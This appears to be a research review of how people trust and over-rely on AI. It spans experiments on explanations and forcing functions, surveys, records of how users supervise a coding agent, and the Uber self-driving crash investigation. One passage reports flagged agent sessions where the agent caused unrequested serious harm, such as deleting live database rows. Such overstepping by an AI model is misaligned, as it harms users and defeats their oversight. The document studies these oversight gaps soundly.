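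*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* concludes that the cases people see matter more than what they are told beforehand. The choice of the 15 cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well people's case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, while the introductory information added about 3%. However, the AI was more accurate on some sets of cases than on others, so someone who gave every prediction the same rating would seem well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another without having learned anything. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings, so much of the 31% may reflect differences in the AI's accuracy rather than in people's trust.

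General information about a system's limits can also make people reject good advice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned some high school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations that were wrong half the time, and they adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. The text did not significantly reduce this overreliance, but it made students more likely to ignore correct recommendations.

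Directly telling people to be sceptical has had a similar result. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, published by the German research centre TRR 318, describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice gradually became worse. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

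These warnings tell people that a system can be wrong but not when, so people have little to guide them beyond general caution. More specific advice may work better. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, tested a short animation and a set of images with Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Participants rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions, on a scale up to 5. For higher-risk questions, the average rating was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 among those who saw the images and 2.42 among those who saw the animation. Neither intervention affected ratings for lower-risk questions.

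Participants therefore became more selective, even though their overall trust in ChatGPT fell. But the trial measured intentions in imagined situations, and it classified questions by how much harm a bad answer could do rather than how often ChatGPT gets them wrong. The results are better evidence that people can learn to consider the stakes than that they can learn to recognise mistakes.

### Explanations

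An AI's explanation could help people find a flaw in its reasoning, but could also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment that showed participants an AI's answer first and then its explanation. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose over these stages, although the explanations did not make them more accurate.

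Participants had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by always following it. The explanations neither corrected this underuse nor improved people's judgment enough to compensate for it. These accuracy figures don't show why. The explanations may have had little effect, or they may have led people to accept both right and wrong answers, so that the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

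*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether these were right or wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations seem more useful when they contain something people can check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones when sources were provided. They also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied when people working with an AI to answer questions adopt its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's stated confidence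 barely predicted whether people switched.

The finding about sources seems to conflict with the research that Ryser and colleagues summarise, in which people trusted answers with irrelevant or invented references. Both findings could hold if references help only when people open them or when the model tends to provide better sources for its right answers. Otherwise, a reference only makes an answer look more authoritative.

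### Answering first and slowing down

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they can continue. A program might require users to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, or ask them why the AI could be wrong. Unlike explanations, these designs don't depend on people choosing to read carefully. But in earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues, the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones that people found frustrating or cumbersome.

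In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of asking people questions about an AI's plan for a writing task. Before reviewing the draft, some of the 214 participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan. Others considered what would happen if a key step changed, did both exercises, or did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both exercises had no clear benefit, perhaps because the extra questions were tiring. Participants thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, so asking users which safeguard they prefer may be a bad way to choose one.

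Less overreliance on a draft could mean that people recognised its faults or that they had become less willing to accept any draft. In Bo and colleagues' jar task, for example, when the advice left out the final calculation, the proportion of people who moved their estimate toward helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the proportion who moved toward unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. The extra work mostly discouraged people from using any advice, and they spent nearly twice as long on it relative to their first estimate.

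The effect of answering before seeing advice is hard to measure because many experiments require every participant to do so. Bo and colleagues, for example, needed each person's own answer to see whether the advice changed it. They acknowledge that this requirement is itself a cognitive forcing function. Even their group with plain advice had to think about each question alone first, so people who turn to a chatbot immediately may rely on it more than that group did.

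### Remedies that respond to the user's trust

The same message may help someone who trusts a system too much and harm someone who trusts it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) therefore varied the message according to the user's trust. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 simulated patients. After every problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

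The AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. One test used a real language model and 60 laypeople, half of whom received these messages. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy was 67.8% with the messages and 58.4% without them.

Srinivasan and Thomason also add the percentage of right advice that people rejected to the percentage of wrong advice that they accepted. Subtracting this total from 100 gives the difference between their rates of following right and wrong advice. The total was 68.2 with the messages and 83.5 without, so the difference was about 32 points with the messages and 17 without them. This is better evidence of improved resolution than a fall in overreliance alone. Showing the same kinds of explanation on every problem was less useful, and supporting explanations shown this way made the doctors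 less accurate.

Making people wait ten seconds before they could accept advice reduced overreliance when trust was high. Displaying "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice did not help when trust was low. The AI was doing no extra thinking, so any trust gained from this message would have been unwarranted.

The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each. The comparison at moments of low or high trust is not fully randomised, since earlier messages could affect who reached those levels. The method also depends on people reporting their trust after each decision. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the interaction alone, their best method's estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's own ratings. High trust triggers the messages even when it is justified, so a user who rates their trust in an almost perfect AI at 9 out of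 10 would keep receiving reasons to doubt it.

Ding and colleagues' chatbot avoids this last problem in principle by acting on the gap between its estimates of trust and trustworthiness. When it detected overtrust, it showed users a warning to verify the output because the system could make mistakes. The estimate of trust stayed the same in 21 of the 26 steps where this warning was the only intervention, and in 19 of the 29 steps where the chatbot detected no gap and gave no warning, so the warning apparently had little effect.

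The chatbot could also correct or explain its answers. Corrections narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases of detected overtrust, but by raising the estimate of the system's trustworthiness. The user's trust also rose in three of those cases. Explanations that merely added information raised trust in three of four cases of overtrust and narrowed the gap in only one. Ding and colleagues had designed the chatbot to respond to overtrust with explanations, and conclude that this needs to change. With so few cases and no comparison group, the figures are more useful for finding faults in the design than for establishing how people react.

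### Repairing trust after an error

After a mistake, a system can apologise, explain what happened or promise to do better. Whether any of these should restore trust depends on what has changed. Suppose a care robot misses a fall and apologises, and the nurse then trusts it as much as before. If it still misses one fall in ten, the apology has only restored her earlier overtrust. A promise is a good reason to trust the robot more only if someone has fixed the fault and can show that the repair works. An explanation can help even without a repair. If the nurse learns that the robot can't detect falls behind a closed bathroom door, she can check the bathrooms herself and trust it elsewhere.

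Ding and colleagues note that research on trust repair treats explanation and correction as core strategies, and their logs include both. Trust rose after five of nine corrections and fell after three. They suggest that a correction can reduce trust by revealing a flaw the user had not noticed, which may be good if the user had trusted the system too much. Trust rose after seven of the ten explanations that added information without fixing anything.

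The same thing may have happened in Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which participants lost trust in a human adviser even though an AI corrected the adviser's mistake. Kim and colleagues point out that a correction is evidence both that the process can recover from errors and that the adviser needed correcting. Neither study tested apologies or promises, so they can't show whether words alone would restore trust.

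### Remedies for people in other roles

Most participants in these experiments had a reactive role, in which they received an answer and decided whether to accept it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most strategies against overreliance focus on such decisions, and less on people who use AI to produce something. Its remedy, describing values that the AI might have, reduced reliance among people writing with AI. It is harder to say when lower reliance is an improvement in writing, because there is usually no single right answer to measure overreliance against. Ghosh and colleagues' participants also came closer to a proactive role, since they gave the AI further instructions after reviewing its plan and draft.

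Two studies of training provide more direct evidence about proactive users. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), 116 middle school students asked an AI for help with science tasks, and 76 of them had first attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and why they fail. The trained students asked follow-up questions more often (59% compared with 28%), judged more accurately whether the AI's answers were correct, and scored modestly higher on the tasks. This result is more encouraging than Puppart and Aru's, perhaps because the workshop taught students what to do as well as what to worry about.

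Proactive users can also make a system less trustworthy by what they tell it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied conversations in which people worked through a ranking problem with an AI. When users included their own mistakes, the AI tended to repeat them, and both its advice and the users' final results were worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting made the AI less likely to copy users' wrong rankings directly, but did not stop their errors from affecting the advice. A user who takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation may become more confident in their own mistake.

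The closest evidence for the passive role comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment. Most of the other remedies would not suit people in this role. A loan applicant can't use a confidence score that only the loan officer sees, and a nursing home resident can't slow down a nurse's decision. A remedy tested on the officer or nurse could still protect the applicant or resident, but to show this, an experiment would have to measure what happened to applicants and residents as well as how much the staff relied on the system.

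## Surveys and records of everyday use

Most people in these experiments used a system that researchers had chosen, and few used it for more than an hour or two. Surveys and usage records cover the systems people use at work, at home and on the road. The trust people report in surveys seems to conflict with their recorded use, because many people who say they are wary of AI use it regularly.

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG funded the work. Of the respondents, 46% said they were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Yet 66% said they intentionally used AI on a regular basis.

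Those users must include at least 20% of the sample who weren't willing to trust AI, since only 46% were willing. The real share is probably higher, because some of that 46% probably didn't use AI regularly. However, "regular" use didn't have to be frequent. In the questions about work, it covered anyone who used AI at least every few months. That included 58% of employees, but only about a third used AI every week.

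### Opinion polls

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compares five American surveys. It includes only surveys that selected people at random, because polls that anyone can join may be badly wrong. In one poll open to anyone, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

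All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The table shows four of them. The fifth, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, covered 1,320 people.

| Survey in 2026 | People | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Bentley-Gallup, May | 3,270 | nearly 40% more harm than good | 9% more good than harm |
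| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | 55% more harm than good | 34% more good than harm |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society | 2% "extremely good" for society |

Question wording greatly affected the positive figures. Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. In Quinnipiac's poll, only about one person in ten didn't pick a side, which helps explain why its positive figure is almost four times as high as Pew's.

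Americans' use of AI has kept growing while their concern about it has leveled off. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in 2026. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the share who used AI for research rose from 37% to more than half in the year before Quinnipiac's poll, and that only 27% had never used AI.

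None of these questions is about trust. Someone who fears that AI will destroy jobs may still be happy to let it translate a letter, and both attitudes may be justified. In another Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That concern is about systems that don't exist yet, and it implies little about how much people trust the ones they use.

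Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. They matched their respondents to national statistics on age, gender and region, but 51% of the sample had a university education. People who answer online surveys are likely to be better educated and more used to technology than the rest of the population, especially in poorer countries.

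Two surveys produced very different results in Egypt. In Gillespie and colleagues' sample, 83% of Egyptians believed that AI is accurate and helpful, one of the highest figures in the survey. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries, in which optimism generally outweighed concern. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Egypt was one of three exceptions, along with the United States and Palestine. The Gallup figures measure feelings about AI, so Egyptians may find AI both accurate and alarming. But Gillespie and colleagues also asked about feelings, and Egyptians were among the most optimistic people in their survey, so the samples probably differed too.

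### What a trust question measures

When pollsters do ask about trust, they ask about different things:

- Gallup's survey of 37 countries asked whether people trust AI to provide accurate information, and so did NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which tracks Americans' use of AI.
- Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026*, measures whether people trust particular AI brands to do the right thing.
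- Ipsos asks people whether they trust companies that use AI to protect their personal data, and whether they trust AI not to discriminate. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) reproduces both items.
- The Bentley-Gallup survey asked about businesses. Only 27% of Americans trusted them to use AI responsibly, Semafor reports.
- Gillespie and colleagues asked how willing people are to trust AI, meaning to rely on its output or share information with it.

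A person could reasonably trust an AI system in one respect and not in another. A bank customer, for example, might believe that an AI calculates credit scores accurately but that the bank will misuse her data. Gillespie and colleagues found that 65% of people believed AI systems are technically able, but only 52% believed they are safe and ethical. In Finland, half thought AI provides a helpful service, but only a third thought it safe and secure.

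Answers also depend on which use of AI people have in mind and whom it affects. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 52% were willing to trust AI in healthcare, compared with 42% in human resources. In both fields, most respondents would have AI used on them, as patients or job applicants. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves.

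Gillespie and colleagues' measure is the closest to Mayer and colleagues' definition because it concerns willingness to be vulnerable. But the question contains the word "trust", and respondents have to decide what it means. The question also doesn't specify what is at stake, so one person may picture using AI for a recipe and another for a tax return. They could give opposite answers even if they agree about how reliable AI is.

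Asking about "AI in general" is also a problem because many people don't know which of the products they use contain AI. In the same survey, 90% of people used social media, but 47% were unaware that it relies on AI. People can't report their trust in a system they don't know is there. They may still depend on it to select the news they see, which puts them in a passive role toward the AI even as they scroll and click.

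People who have never knowingly used AI can also misunderstand the questions. Gallup tested its questionnaire on such people before its international survey and found that many gave reasoned answers. One non-user in India, for example, explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Gallup took these answers as a sign that it could ask non-users about their attitudes, but planned to keep checking how well they understood the questions. Even when non-users understand a question, their answers may be sensible summaries of the news and still predict little about how much they would rely on an AI.

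Trends are also uncertain because the products change. Gillespie and colleagues compared their results with their earlier survey of 17 countries, conducted in late 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. Over the same period, employees' use of AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had experienced AI's errors and adjusted their trust, which they call "a healthy recalibration". This is plausible, but the meaning of "AI" had also changed. Someone who thought of satellite navigation in 2022 and a chatbot in 2024 could have reported lower trust in the second survey without having changed their mind about either.

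Calling the change healthy also assumes that people had trusted AI too much before, and an opinion survey can't show that because it doesn't measure how well the systems work.

### Drivers' opinions and drivers' attention

Polls about cars show a similar gap between the public and regular users. In a survey by the American motoring association AAA in early 2025, 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in it, and 61% said they would be afraid to. Few of these drivers had ridden in one, so most were imagining what it would be like to be a passenger.

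Owners of partially automated cars were much more confident. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three such systems, 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

This survey is better evidence of overtrust than any general question about AI because the correct answer is known. All three systems required driver supervision, so none of the cars should have been treated as self-driving. The differences between brands may have several causes. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and the name "Autopilot" suggests more independence than "Assist". Buyers also chose their own cars, so people already inclined to trust automation may have preferred the more ambitious systems.

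The owners' views are compatible with the public's, because a person can be afraid of a car with no driver and comfortable in one that lets them take over. A survey of regular users would also leave out people who disliked driver assistance, because they would have stopped using it.

Recordings from inside cars show how drivers' behavior changes over time. For a study published in 2020, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed 20 volunteers for a month, half of them in a Volvo that could both keep its lane and adjust its speed. By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the system, such as looking at a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The same groups' later studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers are consistent with this finding.

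These studies recorded whether drivers were watching, which is the behaviour that matters for a reactive role. They also followed the same drivers over time, which avoids comparing new users with people who chose to keep using the system. But a few dozen volunteers driving for a month have too few emergencies to show how often inattention leads to a crash. The volunteers also knew about the cameras and may have behaved better as a result.

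### Supervising a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including through its coding agent, Claude Code, up to early 2026. By default, Claude Code users had to approve each of the agent's actions, but they could switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions.

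This resembles the growing complacency of the Volvo drivers, except that experienced users also stopped the agent more often while it was working. They interrupted 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work between the agent's start and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

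That reading is reasonable, and it would mean that users had replaced one reactive task with another. But Anthropic also notes that users may simply have got round to changing a default setting they never liked, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction however closely anyone watches.

The last possibility matters because experienced users could interrupt more often than newcomers yet catch a smaller share of faulty turns. Suppose tasks go wrong in 10% of newcomers' turns and 30% of experienced users' turns. Newcomers who interrupt 5% of turns could catch up to half of the faulty ones, while experienced users who interrupt 9% could catch at most 30%.

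Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than faults. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the same mix applied to experienced users, they would stop the agent to correct or inform it in about 3% of turns.

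The people with 750 sessions were also unusual. The analysis covered users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached that number by mid-February had averaged about five sessions a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before. The rise from 20% to 40% therefore reflects both individual users changing and others leaving, and Anthropic's figures don't separate the two.

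Supervision also depends on the agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. If it asks when it is likely to be wrong, users can reasonably watch it less closely, like drivers at SAE level 3, who wait for the car to request help. But Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is useful but doesn't require the agent to detect a danger.

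Other records suggest that some of the extra reliance was justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction from an expert in the subject led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions also succeeded about twice as often when success required firm evidence, such as passing tests.

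The people who delegated most also tended to get the best results. They may have been good at judging what to delegate, or they may have given clearer instructions that made the agent more dependable. Either would be a good reason for experienced people to rely on the agent more. But Anthropic used Claude to estimate both the users' expertise and most of the outcomes from transcripts, and could not observe whether anyone later used the code.

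### What a 97% approval rate can show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. The company suggested that many users were clicking through without reading. But careful users would also have a high approval rate if most requests were safe. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, only 0.1 percentage points less than someone who approves everything without reading.

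The general relation is

A = (1 − d)(1 − f) + dm

where A is the approval rate, d is the share of requests that are dangerous, f is the rate at which the user rejects safe requests, and m is the rate at which the user approves dangerous ones. Overtrust would show up in m. But if d is 0.001, then m can go from 0 to 1, from perfect vigilance to none, and A will change by only a tenth of a percentage point. Almost everything in the approval rate comes from f, which depends on how often users dislike a harmless request.

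When users approve 97% of requests, they reject 30 in every 1,000. If only one of the 1,000 is dangerous, at least 29 of the rejected requests were safe, whether or not users caught the dangerous one. A 97% approval rate would show that users miss many dangerous requests only if such requests were common. If 5% of requests were dangerous, for example, users must have approved at least two in every five of the dangerous ones. Researchers can directly measure the share of dangerous requests that users approve only if they know which requests are dangerous, as in Anthropic's experiment with hired testers, who missed most of them.

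The 97% approval rate also leaves out people who have chosen not to be asked. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve such commands in advance, and many are broad enough to allow nearly any command. These choices are clearer evidence of reliance than the approval rate, because users who bypass the requests can't be reading them.

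Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its single requests. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. They probably do, but the two kinds of rejection also mean different things. A user may reject a perfectly safe plan because they wanted something else. Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When users discuss a plan, they are actively making decisions. By the time a request to run a command appears, they have left most decisions about how to do the work to the agent, and may have no opinion about the command unless it looks alarming.

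Better evidence that people approve harmful actions comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session had caused and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions that used manual approval and 2.4% of those in which an automated check reviewed the agent's actions. Manual approval evidently didn't prevent this harm, although some of it may have come from commands that users had approved in advance. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, which were presumably much worse than average. The two groups may also have involved different kinds of work, since users chose which kind of approval to use.

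### Who holds the records

Anthropic owns nearly all of this evidence and also sells the agent. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Even Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations, for privacy reasons, so they relied on Claude to classify them.

In February, the company concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, which suggests that people rely on the agent too little. In August, it concluded that users approve the agent's requests too readily, which suggests that they rely on it too much. Both conclusions could be true, since an agent may be ready for longer tasks while its users miss the occasional dangerous command. But both favour a product that asks for permission less often, and the August figures appeared in the announcement of such a product.

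Other companies' records are no easier to check, and may measure different things. The company behind Cursor, a rival coding tool, reports that its software interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats in automatic review mode, whereas Anthropic's 5% and 9% figures are for users interrupting the agent. jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines usage data from Claude Code with records of programmers' output on GitHub. This analysis comes from outside Anthropic, but its dataset is also proprietary.

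Carmakers likewise hold the largest records of how people use driver assistance. IIHS collected independent data on a few dozen volunteers by lending them cars fitted with its own cameras. Nobody outside the companies has done the same for coding agents on a comparable scale. The records also follow only the user, so someone in a passive role, such as a customer whose data an agent deletes, appears in them only as part of the damage.

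### Low trust and heavy use

Stated trust and use conflict much less when both refer to the same thing. When Gillespie and colleagues asked employees about trusting AI for work, 53% were willing to, close to the 58% who used it at work at least every few months. The gap is wider when trust in AI systems in general is compared with use of the particular tools people have chosen.

Some of the remaining gap between trust and use is reasonable because the stakes are low. A person who thinks a chatbot is right only 60% of the time can sensibly use it to suggest names for a cat. Convenience makes such uses attractive. In organisations that use AI, 67% of employees said it had made work more efficient, and 72% of employees who used AI admitted putting less effort into their work because of it.

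Others may feel they have little choice but to use AI. Almost half of employees (48%) were concerned about being left behind if they did not use it, and 43% of those who used it at work said they at least sometimes felt unable to complete their work without it. People in this position may rely heavily on AI without trusting it much.

Gillespie and colleagues tested several explanations together, using data from employees whose organisations use AI. They estimated how strongly each factor predicted two outcomes: how often employees use AI at work, and how critically they engage with it, for example by checking its output. A coefficient further from zero means a stronger association when the other factors stay the same.

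| Factor | Frequency of use | Critical engagement |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Organisational strategy, culture and support for AI literacy | 0.23 | not listed |
| Performance benefits | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Responsible AI governance | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trust in AI at work | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Negative effects of AI at work | −0.05 | 0.06 |

Trust was one of the weakest predictors of how often people used AI, far behind literacy and encouragement from their employer. But it was the second strongest predictor of how critically they used it, and people who trusted AI more were less critical. Trust may therefore be more closely related to whether people check AI's output than to whether they use AI.

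The low figure for use may understate the effect of trust. Trust and frequency of use at work had a correlation of 0.46 before Gillespie and colleagues took the other factors into account. If people who trust AI go on to learn more about it, some of trust's effect will appear in the table as an effect of literacy. Use could also increase trust. Gallup's survey found that frequent users trust AI more, but Diego-Rosell told Gault that he did not know whether experience makes people comfortable with AI or people who already trust it are more willing to use it. Finding out would require following the same people from before they started using AI.

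Among employees who used AI, 66% said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it, including 42% who had done so at least sometimes and 24% who had done so only rarely. 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Gillespie and colleagues think the true figures may be higher, since people tend to hide behaviour that reflects badly on them.

Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to say that they engaged critically with AI most of the time (53% compared with 40%). They were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%), even after Gillespie and colleagues allowed for how often they used AI. The same person can do both, such as an accountant who checks every figure that AI puts into a tax return but sends out its meeting notes unread. That would be good judgment if errors in the notes do little harm.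 Another accountant might check the notes but not the tax return, and would give the same answers because the survey had no question about which outputs people left unchecked.

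## Accident investigations and public inquiries

Accident investigations and public inquiries start from a harm and work backwards to its causes, whereas usage records mainly cover a system's operators and so contain little about the people it harms. Investigators can recover a machine's data, question the people who ran it and sometimes compel a company or government to hand over documents, so they can often establish what a system did from moment to moment and which assumptions about it were wrong.

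Investigations can't establish how common a user's assumptions about an autonomous system are. If a driver crashes because he expected his car to stop for a parked lorry, investigators will find the same thing whether he was the only driver who believed this or one of a million. They also know how events turned out, which can make a risk look more obvious than it did to the people who took it.

### The test car in Tempe

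On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had an experimental system that did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped in advance. An operator sat in the driver's seat with instructions to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

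The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs, footage from a camera facing the operator, and records from her video-streaming account.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
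| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" (an unknown object), and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and begins a one-second pause before any emergency response | Looking down |
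| About 1 | Still pausing | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough to stop but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

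Uber built in the one-second pause because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When only very hard braking could prevent a collision, the system waited while it checked the danger and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert her when the pause began, so it depended on her to notice the danger herself while she was depending on it to drive. If the car could still avoid the collision after the pause, it would brake as hard as its programmed limits allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

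She was looking down toward the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and a television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log contains no such activity.

Her beliefs about the car are harder to establish. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and may well have come to expect that nothing would happen. But like the Volvo drivers in the IIHS study, she could also have understood the risk and taken it anyway. The logs show that about 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to a prompt while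 a show was streaming. If she was relying on the car to warn her of danger, she was wrong about when it would do so.

Uber put too much trust in its operators. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second person in each car. It had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, in less than a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The operator in the crash had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance, but these were poor evidence of whether she watched the road.

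The company had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Each decision had a technical or operational reason, but together they left one person as the main safeguard.

Uber's software did not allow for jaywalkers, although the company's training showed that it knew about the danger. Trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies representing pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. Verifying that the software followed its design would not have made the car safe, because the design left out a hazard that the company expected.

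The operator looked down for about a third of the trip, so there was roughly a one in three chance that she would be looking down just before the crash even if her distraction did not contribute to it. Investigators therefore examined what an attentive driver could have done. They watched police repeat the approach at the same time of night, checked the lines of sight and used measurements of the car's braking. They concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

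Other reconstructions are less independent. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its braking system would have avoided her in 17, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber simulated the crash with revised software and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Both companies had an interest in these results, although a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also suggested that the standard Volvo could have avoided the collision or greatly reduced its speed. Uber's engineers had revised their software after learning how it failed in Tempe, so its success in that simulation is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar danger.

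Hindsight also makes the one-second pause look worse than it may have looked beforehand. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be reasonable in an experimental system that often raised false alarms. It objected to the combination of the delay, a design that ruled out hard braking when it would only soften an impact, and the lack of other safeguards. Uber later removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45.

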